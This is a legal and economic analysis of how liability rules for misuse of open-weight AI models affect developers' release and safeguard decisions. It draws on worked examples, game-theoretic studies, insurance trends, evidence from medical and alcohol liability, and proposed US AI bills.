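Suppose publishing a model is worth $2 million to the developer and $10 million to society as a whole, including the developer. The other figures match those in the earlier example with durable safeguards, and the developer's only alternative is to keep the model private and earn nothing. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars and assumes that a court applying negligence requires heavy precautions.

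| Rule | Developer's lowest cost of publishing | What the developer does | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the misuser is liable | 0 | Publishes without precautions | 6.0 |
| Strict liability, several | 1.05 | Publishes with moderate precautions | 7.2 |
| Strict liability, joint and several | 2.585 | Withholds | 0 |
| Negligence, several | 1.05 | Publishes with moderate precautions | 7.2 |
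| Negligence, joint and several | 1.1 | Publishes with heavy precautions | 7.4 |

Strict joint and several liability gave the developer the right incentive to take precautions, but here it produces the worst result because the developer weighs almost all of the harm against only a fifth of the benefit. If the developer captured just over a quarter of the $10 million benefit, it would publish with heavy precautions.

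No amount of strict liability leads the developer to publish with heavy precautions. If it would pay less than $20 million after a harm, it publishes without precautions, and between $20 million and $68 million it publishes with moderate ones. It would prefer heavy precautions to moderate ones only above $80 million, but it already withholds the model above $68 million. Negligence can lead it to publish with heavy precautions because a developer that meets the standard owes no damages.

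The same feature becomes a weakness when publication brings little benefit. If the total gain is only $2.2 million, society is better off without the model, because precautions and expected harm cost $2.6 million even when precautions are heavy. Under negligence with joint and several liability, the developer still publishes because it gains $2 million and pays $1.1 million, leaving society $0.4 million worse off. Under strict joint and several liability, the developer withholds the model, as it should. The remaining rules lead to losses of $0.6 million or $1.8 million.

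Economists call this an activity-level problem. In negligence cases, courts usually examine how carefully someone did something, and less often whether they should have done it at all. A court could correct the mistake by treating publication itself as negligent. The developer would then face the full $99 million and withhold the model. But the court would need a reasonable estimate of the total benefit, most of which goes to people who are not parties to the case. If it counted only the developer's $2 million, it would also discourage publication of the model worth $10 million.

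When hosting is profitable, less liability can be enough to change the decision. If hosting the model without publishing it would earn the developer $1.2 million after all costs, including liability, the developer still publishes when only misusers are liable. It hosts under every other rule in the table, because publishing would earn it at most $0.95 million. Some users would still benefit from the hosted model, but Hugging Face's experience shows that hosted access is not always a substitute for published weights.

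Developers consider more than money when deciding whether to release a model. Under Tse and colleagues' framework, a developer suspends or postpones a release if the model crosses certain red lines, and publishes in full only if the risk would remain acceptable after someone removed the safeguards or trained the model for harmful use. A developer that follows such a policy may withhold a profitable model even if it expects never to pay damages. The release condition is therefore more useful for predicting which way a change in liability will push a developer than for predicting whether it will release a particular model.

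### Harmless users and the price of zero

In an ordinary market, liability can drive away harmless customers and leave the harmful ones. Hay and Spier give the example of a product that costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine percent of buyers are harmless and value it at $12.99. The other 1% value it at $310.01 and cause $300 of harm each. None of them could pay damages.

If only buyers are liable, competition brings the price down to $10 and everyone buys. If manufacturers must pay for the harm instead, the price rises to $13 to cover average damages of $3 per unit. Harmless buyers stop buying, because the product is worth a cent less than that to them. Manufacturers now sell only to harmful buyers and have to charge $310. The harmful buyers still pay, so the rule removes nearly all of the benefit without preventing any of the harm.

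Making manufacturers pay what buyers can't may do more harm than good if harmful buyers are less sensitive to price than harmless ones. If harmful buyers are more sensitive, it works better than holding only buyers liable. Compulsory insurance for buyers could distort the market in the same way if insurers can't tell harmful buyers from harmless ones.

Suppose instead that a developer gives 100 people, in the same proportions, an AI model that costs nothing to copy. The price cannot rise, so no users are driven away. The developer expects to pay $300 in damages and publishes only if its own gain is larger. Withholding the model would prevent $300 of harm but deprive the 99 harmless users of benefits worth $1,286. A charge of $3 per copy would cover the damages and keep every user, but the developer could not reliably collect it, because anyone with the weights can pass them on.

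Withholding can still affect harmless and harmful users unequally. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, both sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders look for substitutes when a developer keeps a model private. Under the paper's illustrative figures, 61% of the attackers have an adequate substitute after a year, compared with 50% of the defenders. These attackers resemble Hay and Spier's harmful buyers, who stay in the market whatever the price. But many opportunistic misusers would not make the effort to find a substitute, so withholding is more effective against them.

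### A game about how open to make a model

In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study a developer that chooses how much of its model to open and a specialist company that adapts the model for a particular use. A regulator sets a threshold for calling a model open and a penalty for models that fall below it. The penalty can represent the cost of legal duties that open models avoid.

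The developer and the specialist first agree how to divide the revenue. The developer then picks a level of openness between 0 (closed) and 1 (fully open), and the specialist decides how much to improve the model. More openness lowers the specialist's costs and the developer's hosting costs, but the developer gives up revenue for only a reputational benefit.

Without regulation, developers of high-performing models tend to keep them closed, because they can earn enough without a specialist's improvements. A penalty changes this only if it is large enough. Let θ be the threshold, F the penalty, a₀ the model's original performance and a₁ its performance after the specialist's work. For each unit of final performance, s is the developer's share of revenue from a closed model, r its reputational benefit from an open one and c the cost of hosting. A developer that would otherwise stay closed opens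 its model to the threshold if:

F > θ[(s − r − c)a₁ + a₀]

The a₀ term accounts for the higher documentation and safety costs of opening a better model. If a₀ and a₁ are both 1, s is 0.5, r is 0.15, c is 0.01 and θ is 0.5, the penalty has to exceed 0.67, in the same units as revenue, to make the developer open the model further. A smaller penalty costs the developer money without making the model more open. If the threshold and the penalty are both too high, the developer releases nothing. For weaker models, some combinations of threshold and penalty leave both the developer and the specialist better off, because the specialist improves the model more.

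Qiu and colleagues' game includes no victims and no liability for misuse, but liability is easy to add. Suppose a fully open model carries expected damages of 0.4 and a partly open one proportionally less. Opening the model halfway then adds 0.2 in expected damages, so the developer will do it only if the penalty for staying closed exceeds 0.87. Exempting open models from regulation therefore encourages openness, while holding their developers liable for misuse discourages it, and a forecast that considers only one of these policies could be wrong.

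The game also represents openness as a single number, although a developer can publish weights without training data or the reverse. It has only one developer, so it leaves out competition, which is one of the main reasons to publish.

### A game about when to release it

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) consider release timing instead. An AI company decides whether to release a new model to everyone at once, give it to defenders some weeks before everyone else, or give it to nobody. A defender and an attacker then race to patch or exploit the same software flaws. Each week the defender can try to find a flaw, write a patch, test it or ship it. The attacker can try to find a flaw, build an attack and use it, or work out an attack from a shipped patch. Users take about nine weeks to install a patch, so the attacker can do damage even after the defender has shipped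 it.

The attacker needs fewer steps, so giving both sides a better model does little for the defender. As their shared model improved from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 while the defender's losses hardly changed. Giving defenders early access helped more. For Mythos Preview, the company's best choice was to give defenders the model 24 weeks early, which reduced the frequency of attacks to 0.27. When Landolt and colleagues varied their assumptions about the models' capabilities, early access for defenders was the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases.

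The exact number of weeks is highly uncertain. Landolt and colleagues estimated the models' abilities by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts, and they considered no more than three flaws at a time. They also had no public data on what delay costs a company. When they assumed a higher cost, the best delay became shorter.

Their game is not specific to open weights and does not include liability. The company counts all the defender's losses as its own. A real company might count only the losses for which it expects to pay. If it expected to pay 30% of them, it would make the same decision as if it counted all of them and delay cost more than three times as much, so it would tend to choose a shorter delay. A company that expected to pay nothing would release the model to everyone at once, unless it had other reasons to wait.

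Delay can also make it worthwhile to publish a model that strict liability would otherwise keep unreleased. In this version of the earlier example, the model is still worth $2 million to its developer, and a delay costs the developer $350,000 but lets software companies fix enough flaws to lower the chance of harm by one percentage point. Under strict joint and several liability, heavy precautions and the delay bring the total cost of publishing down to $1.945 million, so the developer delays publication rather than withholding the model. Under several liability, the delay would save only $300,000 in damages, so the developer publishes immediately. Under negligence, a developer that already meets the standard of care has no reason to wait unless a court would consider immediate publication careless.

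A delay helps only if defenders use it to protect themselves before attackers find another model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives a formula for the chance that a typical defender does so. If defenders need an average of about five months to put their protection in place and attackers need just over a year to find a substitute, a six-month delay gives a typical defender about a 60% chance of being protected in time. A two-week delay, which is how long Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, gives about a 9% chance. The times for defenders and attackers are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

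The same paper compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards was best for society in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. With a wider range of assumptions, permanent control was best almost as often as publishing with safeguards. The percentages are not probabilities, but they give a reason to doubt any liability rule that leads to the same release decision for every model.

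### Contracts and separate companies

A developer can also try to shift its liability to someone else. Some developers attach behavioural rules to their licences. According to the think tank CEPA, "responsible AI" licences usually have about 13 provisions, including bans on unlawful activity and disinformation. A licence could also include an indemnity, in which the user promises to reimburse the developer for any claims. Neither kind of term binds a victim who never agreed to the licence.

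An indemnity is valuable only if the person who gave it can pay. In the earlier example with a solvent downstream modifier, the developer and the modifier each paid $49.5 million under joint and several liability. If a court enforced an indemnity from the modifier, the modifier would pay the whole $99 million. The developer would then have less reason to spend money on safeguards, although the modifier might refuse to use a model that lacked them. An indemnity from an anonymous modifier, or from a misuser with $1 million, would barely reduce what the developer pays. Indemnities are therefore most useful when they come from established businesses, which are the least likely to cause deliberate harm.

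A developer can also publish through a separate company with few assets. Suppose that company has $5 million and a court can collect nothing from anyone else. Even under strict joint and several liability, the company expects to lose only $200,000 if it takes no precautions, because it has a 4% chance of losing its $5 million. It publishes without safeguards, and society's net gain is $6 million, the same as when only the misuser is liable. A negligence rule does no better, because heavy precautions would cost the company $1.1 million, more than the $200,000 it expects to lose without them.

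Courts can sometimes disregard a separate company, for instance when its owners used it to commit fraud, but they are reluctant to do so merely because it has little money. Victims have a better argument if the parent company trained the model or decided to publish it, because they can then sue the parent for its own carelessness. A small independent developer has little money to lose even without a separate company, so strict rules may deter only large developers from publishing.

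### Insurance and its exclusions

Insurance replaces an uncertain loss with a regular payment. For a developer facing a 1.5% chance of paying $99 million, a fair premium would be about $1.5 million, and an insurer would add its costs and profit. A large company may prefer to bear the risk itself, but a medium-sized one may be unwilling to publish without insurance because a single judgment could bankrupt it.

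Insurers have started to exclude AI from standard policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three generative AI exclusions written by ISO, an organisation that drafts standard insurance wording. The first removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The third removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that deals with products. This third exclusion is probably the most relevant to a developer whose model someone uses in an attack.

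Jergler reported in July that insurers were still deciding how widely to use the exclusions. By September, ISO's generative AI exclusion was already on thousands of policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

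Some insurers are moving in the other direction. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and finds specialised policies for problems such as false output and declining performance. It relies on what insurers say publicly, so it does not show which claims they would pay.

The hardest risk to insure, according to one analysis, is a fault in one widely used model that harms many insured companies at once. Insurers usually rely on losses being independent, so that premiums from the many customers who suffer no loss pay for the few who do. A published model could break that assumption if criminals everywhere used it for the same kind of attack. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also separates catastrophic risks from ordinary ones. It reports that brokers generally expect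 existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, but that exclusions are becoming more common.

Insurance exclusions could affect even a careful developer's decision to publish. Under a negligence rule, the developer would expect to pay no damages, but it would still have to pay lawyers to prove that it had been careful. Liability insurance often covers those legal costs, but an exclusion could leave the developer to pay them itself. A developer with almost nothing to lose might publish without insurance. Exclusions therefore matter most to developers that are large enough for victims to sue but would go bankrupt if they lost.

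### Developers beyond a court's reach

Critics of restrictions on open models say foreign developers will replace any American developer that withdraws. An opinion piece in The Hill warns that restricting open models would leave "a vacuum for Chinese AI labs to fill", and R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that fear of open-source AI is ceding ground to China. The Hill piece is about export controls and licensing, but the argument applies to liability too. If American courts cannot collect from a foreign developer, liability may reduce the supply of American weights without reducing misuse.

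The substitutes exist. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. Chinese models have also overtaken American ones in downloads from Hugging Face, according to Just Security, a website on law and policy. R Street Institute reports that GLM 5.2 performed within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price.

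But China gained this lead without any American verdict against an open-weight developer, so liability is unlikely to be the main reason for it. The Manhattan Institute attributes the popularity of Chinese models largely to price. It says leading American companies withhold even their older models partly because they fear distillation, in which a competitor trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Removing liability would leave those reasons in place. Adding liability might also change fewer American releases than critics expect, because the largest companies already withhold their best models.

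An American developer could also move abroad. If courts apply the law of the place where the injury happened, moving would not change which liability rule applies, but it could make a judgment harder to collect. The developer would have to leave little behind, because a court could still reach its American offices, bank accounts and customers' payments. Moving therefore makes most sense for a developer that earns little in the United States and so has less to lose there anyway.

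Victims could sue American companies that host Chinese models or build products with them for their own negligence, as well as suing the foreign developers. According to Just Security, US officials have also suggested banning Chinese models from government systems and using emergency powers to restrict commercial transactions involving them. These measures might influence businesses, but they would not stop criminals from downloading the models.

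The Chinese government could restrict the publication of open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in a July speech for openness and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. Z.ai's short delay and Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material show that Chinese companies sometimes take precautions even when they have little fear of American courts.

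The argument about foreign substitutes also weakens the case for safeguards. If a foreign model is just as capable and easier to misuse, most misusers will choose it, and heavy precautions on an American model will prevent little harm. The precautions could still protect the American developer from liability. Suppose only one misuser in ten would choose the American model once it had heavy precautions. Under strict joint and several liability, the developer's expected damages would fall from about $1.5 million to $150,000, and it would publish instead of withholding. Liability would then discourage publication less than critics fear, but much of the developer's spending on safeguards would only send misusers to the foreign model.

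The benefit of withholding a model therefore depends largely on how good the substitute is at the particular crime. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of the gap in hacking ability suggests that an American company might delay misuse by four to seven months if it withholds a leading model. If software companies use that time to fix flaws, liability that leads developers to withhold models can still prevent harm, even if a Chinese developer later publishes an equally capable one. Otherwise, harmless users lose access to the model for those months and the victims gain very little.

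## What other industries show about liability, care and supply

Economic theory predicts that a company facing a larger share of a loss will take more care, stop supplying the product, or both. Nobody appears to have measured this for AI models, but researchers have studied how other businesses and professionals responded when their liability changed. Laws that make bars liable for drunk drivers are associated with fewer deaths, and lawsuits over medical implants led plastics makers to stop supplying them. However, doctors in American maternity wards seem to have taken more care after states restricted joint and several liability.

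### Joint and several liability in childbirth

Many American states have restricted joint and several liability since the 1980s, which reduced the share of the loss that a solvent defendant could be made to bear. Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, found that these reforms made such defendants more careful in childbirth, so a larger share of the loss does not always lead a solvent defendant to take more care.

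The study used a 10% sample of birth certificates from 1989 to 2001 in states that changed their injury laws during that period. It compared births in the same counties before and after each change and allowed for a separate trend in each state. It counted a reform only if the new law required a defendant to be at least 50% responsible before they could owe the whole award.

After these reforms, caesarean sections fell by about 7%, and complications that doctors can sometimes prevent, such as excessive bleeding, fell by 13%. Caps on damages for pain and suffering raised caesareans by about 5% and preventable complications by 6%, although the second result was less robust. Neither reform changed the rate of complications that doctors can't prevent, such as breech births, which suggests that the doctors' behaviour had changed rather than the mothers' health. Newborns' Apgar scores, a quick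 measure of their condition after birth, did not change either.

Currie and MacLeod's explanation is that joint and several liability makes doctors and hospitals pay for each other's mistakes. In a simplified version of their model, a doctor expects to pay λD + (1 − λ)S, where D is the expected cost of the doctor's own errors, S is the expected cost of errors by hospital staff, and λ is the weight on the doctor's own errors. The reform raises λ. Suppose D and S are both $10,000 a year. The doctor expects to pay $10,000 whatever λ is, but halving their own errors saves them $3,000 if λ is 0.6 and $5,000 if it is 1. In this case, the reform gives the doctor more reason to take care without raising the amount they expect to pay. Nobody can measure λ directly, so the only evidence for this explanation is that the results fit it.

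Court rulings that struck down reforms provide a further test, because the older rule can then apply even to injuries that happened before the ruling. A new law normally applies only to injuries that happen after it passes. Doctors who expected a reform to be struck down therefore had a reason to change their behaviour before the ruling. Preventable complications rose in the 12 months before courts overturned restrictions on joint and several liability, but did not detectably change in the 12 months before new restrictions began.

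The study has two main weaknesses as a guide to what a developer would do. First, states often adopted several reforms together, which makes their effects harder to separate. For example, about 60% of births under a cap on pain-and-suffering damages also took place under restricted joint and several liability. Second, doctors rarely pay damages themselves, because their insurers pay and do not raise an individual doctor's premiums after a claim. Doctors mainly fear the lawsuit and the harm to their reputation, whereas an uninsured developer would also fear having to pay damages.

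Other studies give mixed support. *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2012) associates the same reform with lower accidental death rates across the United States. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a research review, reports that Iizuka also found fewer preventable complications after the reform, using hospital records from 1994 to 2007. But Yang, Studdert and Subramanian (2012), in *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?*, found no association between adverse birth outcomes and either insurance premiums or tort reforms. This may conflict less with Currie and MacLeod's results than it appears, since they found no effect on newborns' condition either.

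These results show that giving a larger share of liability to the party who can pay does not always produce more care. It can weaken the link between a party's conduct and what it pays, and reduce others' incentive to prevent the harm. Unlike a hospital, however, a judgment-proof misuser will not take more care when the developer pays less. Under several liability, the misuser's unpaid share falls on the victims, who could not have prevented the crime.

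The childbirth results are more relevant when a solvent downstream modifier shares the blame. Suppose the victims sue only the developer because it is richer, and a contribution claim against the modifier would cost the developer more than it would recover. The modifier then pays nothing for its carelessness. Under several liability, the victims would have to sue the modifier to recover its share, which might make the modifier more careful.

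Currie and MacLeod also point out that a 50% threshold gives hospitals a strong incentive to keep their share of the fault below it. In the worked example, a developer that reduced its share from 51% to 50% would save $49 million. It might do this by improving its safeguards or by keeping better records of what the modifier did.

### Suppliers that left the implant market

Liability can drive away a supplier whose product played only a small part in causing harm, as a case from the medical implant industry shows. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants in the 1980s, went bankrupt in June 1990 after surgeons began to find that its implants broke apart and damaged bone. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a plastic used in the implants. According to *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), each implant contained about five cents' worth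 of DuPont's material, and the company had earned only a few thousand dollars in total from these sales.

DuPont faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. It won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million, or over $61,000 per lawsuit. These lawsuits were filed even though the law already gave some protection to suppliers of sound raw materials, and DuPont had warned implant makers that they were responsible for deciding whether its plastics were suitable.

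DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which faced similar risks after lawsuits over silicone breast implants, also left the market. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. These companies had little to lose by leaving, since implants provided a tiny part of their revenue.

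Galasso and Luo measured the effect on other implants, such as heart valves and artificial hips. They sorted American medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into about 2,700 narrow categories and compared the categories that were mostly implants with the rest. They left out jaw and breast implants so that problems with those products would not drive the result. After 1990, patenting of other implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. Applications to sell new high-risk implants also fell, by about 50% in Galasso and Luo's preferred estimate.

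Two findings by Galasso and Luo suggest that the loss of suppliers was an important cause of the fall in patenting. They found no significant drop in the number of implant operations, as there might have been if the scandals had frightened patients. Patenting also fell much more among American firms than among foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials outside the United States. Foreign firms faced the same liability when they sold there, so implant makers' own fear of lawsuits is unlikely to explain that difference.

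The plastics makers' own patenting did not fall, so most of the lost innovation was among their customers. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices would have been worth at least $4.1 billion a year, but the estimate does not fully count any injuries patients avoided because fewer new devices reached the market. The study therefore shows that liability reduced supply, but not whether the reduction was bad for society overall.

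Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. It protects suppliers of raw materials and parts for implants if they do not help design, test or produce the implants and what they supply is not defective. By 2016 suppliers had relied on the Act in five cases and won all of them. American firms' patenting of implants, relative to other devices, returned to its earlier level within four or five years.

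The recovery is weaker evidence than the original fall. The difference between the periods before and after the Act was significant only at the 10% level, and implant makers had also found other suppliers and offered stronger indemnities. Patenting did not rise above its earlier relative level to make up for the shortfall, which suggests that the inventions were lost rather than delayed.

### How far a developer resembles a plastics maker

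Like DuPont, an open-weight developer supplies a general-purpose input to many users and earns little or nothing from each one. In both cases, the person most directly responsible for a harm may be unable to pay, so victims sue the supplier. Galasso and Luo say their results might apply to artificial intelligence, because large suppliers in that field serve many small firms and the possible harms are hard to predict.

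DuPont's experience also shows that a supplier can leave a market even when it wins in court. In the earlier release example, a developer gains $2 million from publishing and spends $1.1 million to meet the negligence standard, which leaves it $0.9 million. Suppose it also faces a 1.5% chance of a $40 million legal bill, an expected cost of $0.6 million. The developer still publishes. If it gained only $1.5 million from publishing, it would have $0.4 million left after meeting the standard, and the expected legal bill would lead it to withhold the model.

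Unlike a developer of open-weight models, DuPont could choose its customers. It could refuse to supply plastics for permanent implants and keep selling them for other purposes. A developer can't publish weights for hospitals and programmers while keeping them from criminals, so withholding a model means giving up all the benefits of publication. Developers are therefore less likely to withhold a model when publication is valuable to them, but everyone else loses more when they do. Withholding new models also does nothing about weights that developers have already published.

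Some plastics suppliers stayed in the market by demanding indemnities and proof of insurance from implant makers, which a developer cannot get from anonymous downloaders.

A developer also knows more about the dangerous product than DuPont did. A plastics maker could reasonably say that it did not understand jaw surgery, but a developer designs its model and can test what a misuser could do with it. The 1998 Act requires a supplier to stay out of design, and copying that condition for AI would exclude most developers. An exemption for developers would need a different condition, and it might remove a useful incentive for safer design that never existed for DuPont's plastic.

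Liability reduced innovation in implants, but evidence from other markets suggests that it does not usually do so. Galasso and Luo cite Viscusi and Moore (1993), who found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs spent relatively more on research. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because riskier industries need both more insurance and more research. In earlier work, Galasso and Luo found that patenting of medical devices fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors then had less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries.

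Lawsuits may affect the release of products more than the research behind them. Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, matched lawsuits against leading device makers with the companies' new products. Both the companies that were sued and others selling the same kind of device introduced fewer new products, but their patenting did not slow. If AI companies responded the same way, liability would lead them to publish fewer models without slowing the development of more capable ones.

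### Liability for drunk drivers and gun crime

Laws that make bars liable for harm caused by drunk customers offer a closer parallel to misuse. As of January 2009, 44 states and the District of Columbia had such laws, according to Carrier Management (2013), an insurance trade publication. The laws vary in what victims have to prove.

The Community Guide's *Alcohol Excessive Consumption* reviews 11 studies of these laws. The six that examined deaths in alcohol-related crashes found a median reduction of 6.4%, with estimates between 3.7% and 11.3%. The reductions in all crash deaths were smaller, according to Public Health Law Research. The Community Guide's *Preventing Excessive Alcohol Consumption* cites a study of the contiguous states from 1982 to 1988 that linked the laws to 2.5% fewer deaths among drivers at night.

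States that adopt these laws may also differ in other ways, such as how strictly the police enforce drink-driving rules. Another study avoids part of this problem by looking at two widely publicised lawsuits against bars in Texas. Single-vehicle crashes at night, which often involve alcohol, fell by an estimated 6.6% after one lawsuit and 5.3% after the other. A publicised lawsuit may therefore change behaviour even when the statute stays the same.

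The main weakness of this evidence is that many of the studies predate widespread restrictions on bars' liability. The Community Guide says further research is needed to measure how those restrictions changed the laws' effects. The studies also compare liability with no liability, so they do not show whether a bar that owes 80% of the loss takes more care than one that owes 20%.

A bartender can see that a customer is drunk and stop serving, but open-weight developers have no equivalent control over their users, so the results apply more directly to hosted models. Even for bars, the median reduction in deaths was modest. In the worked example, a 6.4% reduction would lower the chance of harm from 4% to only about 3.7%, compared with the 2.5% assumed for moderate, durable precautions.

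The evidence on gun makers' immunity is much thinner, and there appears to be no reliable estimate of how the federal Act of 2005 changed gun designs, sales or deaths. The Act took effect nationwide at once, so researchers have no unaffected states for comparison. They could compare states that already had immunity laws with states that did not, but manufacturers usually design guns for the national market, so any change in design would reach both groups. The effect may also have been small, since gun makers had rarely lost lawsuits over the misuse of their guns before the Act. Changes in gun deaths since 2005 are therefore poor evidence about immunity for AI developers.

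A single state may be limited in what it can achieve by changing its liability rules for AI. Galasso and Luo cite an argument by Helland and colleagues (2018) about companies that must make the same choices, such as what price to charge, everywhere they sell. If a small state makes such a company bear more liability, sales of a harmful product there can rise. For example, a law that shifts liability from doctors to drug companies may barely change the national price while making local doctors less hesitant to prescribe. Similarly, if a small state shifted liability from businesses using open-weight models to the models' developers, businesses there could use the models more without the models becoming any safer.

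### What AI developers have said and done

There is little direct evidence that fear of liability has changed an open-weight release. Developers and their supporters have often warned that it would, most prominently in 2024, when California considered SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Meta and other companies argued that the bill would discourage the release of open models.

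Meta nevertheless published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, while the legislature was considering the bill, and Llama 3.2 in September, a few days before the governor vetoed it. The prospect of the bill did not stop those releases, but we cannot infer from them what Meta would have done if the bill had become law. A company that expects stricter rules may even have a reason to publish sooner.

Europe provides a clearer case of legal risk affecting a release. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the European Union because regulation there was unpredictable. In the Llama 3.2 licence, Meta then withheld rights to those models from individuals and companies based in the EU. But the dispute was mainly about data protection, not claims by victims of misuse.

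OpenAI and Z.ai cited safety rather than legal damages as their reason for delaying gpt-oss and GLM-5.3, but a concern about safety can include a concern about lawsuits.

Companies' public statements are weak evidence of whether liability affects their release decisions. A company opposing a bill has a reason to exaggerate how much the bill would change its plans. But if a company withholds a model because it fears liability, it has a reason not to say so, because a victim could later use the statement to argue that it knew about the danger. Internal records of release decisions would be better evidence, and lawsuits may eventually make some of them public.

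The EU's new product liability rules could provide a better test because they treat commercial and non-commercial developers differently. Researchers could compare the two groups' releases before and after December 9, 2026, much as Galasso and Luo compared implants with other devices. If commercial developers delayed or withheld more models after that date and non-commercial developers did not, liability would be a plausible explanation. The comparison would still be difficult because commercial developers usually publish more capable models and could have other reasons to become more cautious.

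## Comparing the rules proposed for AI

When someone causes harm by misusing an AI model, the law could hold only the misuser liable, hold the developer liable if it was careless, hold the developer liable however careful it was, or shield developers from liability if they meet certain conditions. Lawmakers and campaigners have proposed versions of all four.

None of the proposals appears to have become law. In its August 2026 tracker of selected federal AI bills, the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one enacted statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent. Bills now before Congress expire when its term ends on January 3, 2027, and two of the main sponsors, Dick Durbin and Cynthia Lummis, are leaving the Senate then. The texts still matter because other lawmakers may copy them.

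These predictions use the earlier example of a release with durable safeguards. A misuser with $1 million causes $100 million of harm, and the developer is 30% at fault. Publishing the model is worth $2 million to the developer and $10 million to society.

### Leaving the loss with the misuser

According to The Fulcrum, one federal policy framework would protect AI developers from liability when a third party misuses their tools. The framework also advises Congress to avoid open-ended liability rules that could lead to excessive lawsuits. With this protection, the developer in the example would publish without precautions, and society's net gain would be $6.0 million, compared with $7.4 million under negligence with joint and several liability.

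Holding only misusers liable works best when safeguards do not survive changes to the model, because developer liability then would not make developers more careful and could only discourage them from publishing. It also spares developers legal bills like the $40 million that DuPont spent on cases it won. But victims would recover only $1 million of their $100 million loss. The Institute for Law & AI told senators that existing law would already "under-deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI", and a misuser-only rule would also remove the negligence claims that existing law may allow.

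President Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, prefer existing liability law to new rules. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making AI's creators pay for the harm it causes is the surest way to make it safe, as Stanciuc reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). But Eastland reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) that few precedents establish who pays or how careful developers must be. Under existing law, a developer could owe anything from nothing to $99 million after the same crime, depending on the state and the jury.

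### Charging developers for carelessness

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent these models, including altered versions, from enabling mass casualties or cyberattacks that caused at least $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sued for damages and penalties, but the bill did not give victims a right to sue. Developers would also have had to be able to shut down the copies of a model they controlled, but not other copies, so the bill did not rule out publishing weights.

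Under SB 1047, a modifier would have become responsible for an altered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. This threshold was easy to apply, but it measured computation and spending rather than danger. A company that spent enough teaching a model accountancy would have become responsible for it, but if someone removed the model's safeguards for $200, the original developer would have remained responsible. The bill would probably have led developers to test more, and to delay release or offer hosted access when the tests went badly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size whether or not people used them in risky settings. SB 53, a narrower law he signed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose safety plans and report incidents but does not assign liability for misuse.

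The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill by Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let victims sue AI developers in federal court. The bill counts financial loss as harm, which would help companies that lose only revenue in a cyberattack. Victims could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in foreseeable ways. A developer could be liable for such a defect even if it had taken all possible care. Bexis (2025), a critic of the bill, objects that the bill's findings draw on chatbot lawsuits in which no court has yet decided who is liable.

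A victim who alleges careless design must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. That could defeat a claim over published weights if no available safeguard would last once the weights are public. The victim might reply that the developer should have offered only hosted access, but the bill defines design by the model's characteristics, training and testing, not by who receives it. The judges in *Merrill* disagreed over a similar question, whether selling a pistol to the public was a design choice.

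The AI LEAD Act counts anyone who uses an AI system, even at home, as a deployer, which includes the misuser. A deployer who intentionally misuses a system is liable as if they had developed it. If the developer also contributed, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This wording is hard to apply to a crime. If "portion" means a share of the fault, the developer pays $30 million. But because the crime needed both the model and the misuser, a court might decide that each caused all of the harm, and the developer would pay $99 million. If courts also treated removable safeguards as a defect, the developer would publish the model with moderate precautions under the first reading and withhold it under the second.

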